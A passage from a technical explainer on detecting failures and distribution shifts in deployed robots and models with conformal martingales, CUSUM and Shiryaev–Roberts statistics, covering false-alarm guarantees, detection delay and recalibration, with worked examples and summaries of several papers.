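A lasting change may be harmless, as when a warehouse starts sending more of the heavy boxes that the robot already handles well. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to calibration data that resembles the new inputs, so that a mild change in the inputs doesn't make the capital grow. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm and the second one doesn't, the inputs probably look the same but their relation to the outcome has changed.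 The guarantee holds only if the weights are right, and Prinster and colleagues later added an assumption missing from earlier versions of their theory.

The scores should come from a model that doesn't adapt during deployment. In tests by Han and colleagues, an adapting forecaster adjusted to a lasting change within one 96-step forecast, and its errors then looked normal again. The errors of the original, frozen forecaster stayed high and could still have revealed the change.

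### Calibrating the capital on whole episodes

To stop an episode in progress, the engineer can still update the capital at every step but replace Ville's limit of 1/α with a conformal one. The capital is then used as a failure score that starts at 1 in every episode, and the limit is the conformal quantile of the highest values it reaches in the calibration episodes. As with any constant limit on the episode maximum, the episode-level false-alarm rate is at most α, however correlated the steps are. If an ordinary grasp multiplies the capital by 32, the limit will be higher than 32.

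The scores used to compute the p-values must come from other episodes, as must the shape of a band. Apart from that, any rule that uses only the steps so far works. For instance, the detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* computes each score from the whole episode up to that point. Cai and Koutsoukos could have set τ this way. With 19 normal drives, the highest sum reached in any of them would have given a 5% guarantee for each new drive.

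Unlike STAC's running total, the capital doesn't automatically grow in slow episodes. Its logarithm is also a running total, but every p-value above 0.25 reduces it. A long calm start can therefore push the capital so low that a later failure goes unnoticed, which can also happen with STAC's total.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) does not assume exchangeability. Its monitors bet against a model's prediction of each step given all the previous ones, so the steps can be correlated as long as the model accounts for the correlation. For a robot, the model could be a world model like the one Ward and colleagues trained on cable handling. The guarantee then requires the model's probabilities to be correct in normal operation. If the model were slightly overconfident, the monitor would slowly accumulate evidence against a healthy robot.

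An engineer can use the capital to watch for both sudden failures and slow drift. During the episode, the monitor compares the capital with its limit. Afterwards, a second martingale ranks the episode's highest capital among those of earlier successes. This works only if alarms don't cut successes short, because the second martingale would otherwise receive the least evidence of drift just when false alarms become common. One solution, also suggested for adaptive thresholds, is to choose a random share of episodes in which alarms don't stop the robot, and to use only those episodes in the second martingale.

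## Detecting that a deployed system has changed

The operator of a deployed robot needs to know whether the current episode is failing and, separately, whether the robot, its policy or its surroundings have changed since calibration. If a robot drops one cup and then works normally for months, the operator needs an alarm only during that episode. A worn gripper may never justify an alarm during an episode, but someone still has to notice and replace it.

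Luo and colleagues argue that it takes several samples to tell a change in conditions from a rare event, so one strange episode can't show that a deployed system has changed. Watching only the success rate isn't enough either, because it may not fall until it is too late. In their example, a bolt slowly loosens while the machine keeps working, until the bolt suddenly falls out.

### Why an old martingale reacts slowly

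A test martingale typically loses capital while nothing is wrong, so it reacts more slowly the longer the robot has worked normally. With the bet 0.5/√p, its capital is typically about 4 × 10⁻⁹ after 100 normal successes.

Smaller bets only delay the problem. Vovk and colleagues simulated a martingale whose bets never change the capital by more than half. After a million normal p-values, its median capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

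Two older statistics avoid this. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic from the 1960s. As *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out, the standard versions make strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. The conformal versions need only a betting function f and the p-values. Both start at 0, and after the n-th success they become

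CUSUM: γₙ = f(pₙ) × max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: ψₙ = f(pₙ) × (ψₙ₋₁ + 1).

If the gambler's capital is below 1, CUSUM tops it up to 1 before the next bet. Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new gambler with a stake of 1 before every episode, and its statistic is the gamblers' total capital.

The constructed run below uses the bet 0.5/√p. The robot changes after the fifth success.

| Success | p-value | Multiplier | Martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
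|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.68 | 2.50 | 8.86 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 1.70 | 6.25 | 24.7 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 4.24 | 15.6 | 64.1 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 10.6 | 39.1 | 163 |

With a limit of 100, Shiryaev–Roberts raises the alarm at the ninth success. If the p-values stay at 0.04, CUSUM raises it at the eleventh and the martingale at the twelfth. The martingale is slower still after a longer normal period. After 100 normal successes, it typically needs 27 p-values of 0.04 to raise the alarm. CUSUM never needs more than six and Shiryaev–Roberts never more than five, however long the robot has worked normally.

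### How long until a false alarm

A limit of 100 keeps the martingale's probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. For the other two, the same limit instead controls the average run length, which is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed.

The proof for Shiryaev–Roberts is based on the gamblers' total money. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair, so their expected total when the alarm sounds equals the expected amount they have staked. They stake 1 per episode, so this is also the expected number of episodes up to the alarm. The total at the alarm is at least the limit c, so the average run length is at least c. With the same bets and limit, CUSUM is never higher than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it can't raise a false alarm any sooner.

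This guarantee permits repeated false alarms. Vovk and colleagues note that if the operator restarts the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic after each one, their long-run frequency is at most 1/c, where c is the alarm limit. A fleet with 500 successes a day and a limit of 10,000 could therefore have a false alarm every 20 days on average.

No detector can have both a finite average run length and a lifetime false-alarm probability below 1, because any chance of never raising a false alarm makes the average run length infinite.

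Early false alarms can also be common when the average time to the first one is long. When Vovk and colleagues simulated Shiryaev–Roberts with a limit of one million, the first false alarm came after 1.125 million observations on average, but in a quarter of the runs it came before 320,000. A badly designed detector could average 1,000 episodes by raising a false alarm immediately half the time and after 2,000 episodes otherwise. Shiryaev–Roberts can't do this because the gamblers have staked at most m by episode m, so the probability of a false alarm by then is at most m/c, where c is the limit. With a limit of 1,000, that probability is at most 10% over the first 100 episodes.

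An operator who plans to recalibrate on a fixed date may prefer to control the probability of a false alarm before then. Under the bound m/c, keeping that probability below 1% over a million observations requires a limit of 100 million, but Vovk and colleagues found by simulation that a limit of 400,000 was enough for CUSUM with their bets.

### What the detectors assume

Vovk and colleagues proposed the method for deciding when to retrain a prediction model. They assume that, until the change, the new observations are exchangeable with the calibration data. In their main test, they trained a model to predict the quality of white wines, then ran the detector on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The alarm thresholds were 100 for the martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and one million for Shiryaev–Roberts.

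The three procedures performed almost equally well, probably because the normal period was short. The choice of score mattered much more. With a neural network's signed prediction error, the median delays were 55, 55 and 51 wines. Ignoring the sign raised them to 88, 88 and 81. The distance to the nearest training example gave the shortest delays, 29, 29 and 27, but it does not use the quality ratings, so it can raise an alarm even if the model still predicts well.

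Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalise the argument about staked money. They define an e-detector as any non-negative statistic M that satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop, as long as nothing has changed. An alarm at a limit of c then gives an average run length of at least c. The definition requires neither exchangeable data nor a single known distribution before the change. The engineer only has to find multipliers whose expected value, given everything so far, is at most 1 in normal operation.

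Suppose an operator accepts failures in up to 10% of episodes and wants to know if the rate rises to 30%. The operator can multiply the statistic by 3 after each failure and by 7/9 after each success. At a failure rate of 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, and at any lower rate it is smaller. The guarantee holds even if the rate varies from day to day, provided it never exceeds 10%. If the rate rises to 30%, CUSUM with a limit of 1,000 takes roughly 40 episodes to raise the alarm.

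Shin and colleagues applied their method to the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before the change. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

### The price of a lifetime guarantee

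A detector that keeps its lifetime false-alarm probability small will be slow to detect late changes. Suppose that after a change every success scores in the top tenth of normal scores, and that an alarm sounds after r such successes in a row. In normal operation, any particular r successes in a row all score that high with probability 10⁻ʳ, so if r is fixed, a false alarm will eventually occur by chance. To keep the total false-alarm probability below 5%, r must be at least four for 100 episodes, six for 10,000 and eight for a million.

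Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that no detector escapes this growth, even if it knows the score distributions before and after the change. If its lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α, then for every large t there is a change time between t and 2t at which the expected delay is at least of the order of

log(t/α) / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart.

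A small modification of Shiryaev–Roberts keeps the growth in detection delay logarithmic, which is tolerable. Shin and colleagues point out that the statistic gains a lifetime guarantee if the gamblers' starting stakes add up to at most 1. Later gamblers then start with less and need longer to reach the limit.

Liu and colleagues use stakes that shrink slowly, and they let each new gambler learn how to bet. In simulations where the average score rose by one standard deviation, an earlier martingale without restarts had a median delay of 24 observations when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. For the later change, the method with restarts detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the earlier method. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, its median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the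 earlier method.

Detection delay also depends on how a statistic restarts. In a mixture martingale, some bets lose faster than others in normal operation. After a long quiet period, nearly all the remaining capital may be in a bet that does badly after the change. The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics of Vovk and colleagues divide the martingale's current capital by its earlier values, so they keep this uneven split. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* gives an example in which their delay grows with the square root of the average run length instead of its logarithm. Splitting every new stake afresh among the bets avoids this. Vovk and colleagues reduce the problem in their martingale by redistributing 1% of its capital evenly at every step.

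Small calibration sets limit all of these methods. Liu and colleagues compare each new score with a fixed reference set and reduce the payoff of every bet in case that set is unrepresentative. The bets gain money only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than a margin, which at 95% confidence is 0.04 for 1,000 reference scores, 0.19 for 50 and 0.31 for 19. With 19 calibration episodes, a change that lowered the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.2 could therefore go unnoticed.

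*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each rank given the previous ranks. For example, if one new success scores above all nine calibration episodes, the next has a 2/11 chance of doing the same, instead of 1/10. Bets based on these probabilities are fair even though the calibration set is fixed.

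But they also prove that with a fixed calibration set, every distribution-free detector has limited power. Suppose that none of nine calibration successes needed a second grasp, and that a worn gripper now makes one in five successes need one. A robot that has always needed a second grasp in one success out of five could produce the same data, because it would complete nine successes without a second grasp with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. If the detector may raise a false alarm in at most 5% of deployments of that unchanged robot, it can detect the worn gripper with probability at most 0.05/0.134, or 37%, however long it runs. With 50 calibration successes, this argument no longer limits the probability of detection.

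### Changes that do no harm

The detector of Luo and colleagues classifies images as old or new, so it would probably raise an alarm if a warehouse changed its lighting, even if the robot there worked as well as before. It raised an alarm in all 100 flight-simulator trials with a slightly turned camera, after 22 episodes on average, and in none of the 100 trials with an unchanged camera. Those alarms were useful because the turned camera made the aircraft run off the runway. Luo and colleagues add that such warnings mainly help with gradual changes, unless many robots collect episodes at the same time.

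Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only when a model's average loss has increased by more than a chosen tolerance. The loss can be any bounded measure of error. For a robot, it could be 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a success. Their test

1. computes an upper confidence limit for the loss in the original conditions from held-out data,
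2. updates a lower confidence limit for the loss in service, valid at all times at once, after each new outcome,
3. raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two confidence limits' error levels. The test needs true outcomes, although they can arrive late or for only some cases. The confidence limits also mean that the loss must rise further before the test raises an alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out examples and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, uncertainty about the original loss added about 2.5 points to the required increase.

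They tested the method on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently triggered an alarm, although this would hardly trouble a human reader. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to trigger one.

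If conditions keep drifting, the test tracks the average loss since deployment, which makes it slow to detect late changes. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 episodes and in 25% after that. Its overall failure rate takes 333 episodes after the change to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step, which makes detection fast again but controls only the average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also looks for harmful changes and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss increases more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests a running average of the loss.

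WATCH, the weighted martingale of Prinster and colleagues, starts reweighting its calibration data only when a second martingale detects a change in the inputs. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. In one test, some photographs were brightened. When the brightening was slight and more than half the images were unaltered, an ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. When the brightening was strong and only 30% were unaltered, WATCH also raised an alarm.

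They also compared how quickly it and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which reweighting the inputs can't correct. The table gives the average detection delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The first two columns of results are for a lifetime false-alarm probability of 1%, and the last two are for an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, lifetime | Loss tracking, lifetime | WATCH, run length | Loss tracking, run length |
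|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the lifetime guarantee, WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as tracking losses did. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods controlled only the average run length, so an operator who accepts occasional false alarms loses little speed by tracking losses. Tracking losses also shows directly whether the change does harm.

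The weighting works only if the calibration set contains something like the new conditions. It can give more weight to calibration episodes with heavy boxes, but it can't help if there were none. Knowing the cause of a change also helps the operator choose a response. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several martingales at once to identify the cause, and they test the approach in simulation and on hardware.

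### When to recalibrate the episode threshold

An engineer can check whether an episode threshold still fits by updating a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic after each successful episode, using one p-value based on that episode's highest score or largest scaled deviation. The threshold's guarantee requires new successes to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, and an alarm is evidence that they no longer are.

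Many small p-values suggest that false alarms have become more frequent than intended, while many large ones suggest that the threshold is now higher than necessary and may miss failures. The engineer can run a separate statistic to detect each change. If both statistics have a limit of c, the average run length of the pair is at least c/2.

A more direct check counts false alarms. For a threshold calibrated at 5%, the statistic can be multiplied by 3 after a successful episode that triggered an alarm and by 17/19 after one that didn't, so the expected multiplier is 1 when the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. If the rate rises to 15%, CUSUM with a limit of 1,000 typically needs 80 to 100 successes to detect the change. It is slow because the count leaves out how close the other successes came to the threshold. The statistic can also reach its limit when nothing has changed, if an unlucky calibration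 set produced a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 5% from the start. In either case, the right response is to recalibrate with more episodes.

With an adaptive threshold, a count of false alarms would show nothing, so the engineer should monitor the scores themselves.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package with several conformal martingales, treats the response to an alarm as a separate decision. The operator should first check whether the robot still succeeds as often as before. If it does, the monitor may only need a new threshold. If it doesn't, recalibrating on the remaining successes would only stop the monitor from raising alarms about a fault that needs repair, such as a worn gripper.

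The new calibration set should contain only episodes recorded after the change. CUSUM's last top-up gives a rough estimate of when the change happened, because the evidence for it starts there. In the numerical run, the last top-up came just before the sixth success. Only four successes had followed the change when Shiryaev–Roberts raised the alarm, but calibrating a 5% threshold requires at least 19.

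Including those four successes in the new set would tend to make the new threshold too high, because they triggered the alarm with their high scores. It is safer to record 19 or more new successes after the alarm, while a person watches the robot, and then restart the change detector from zero.
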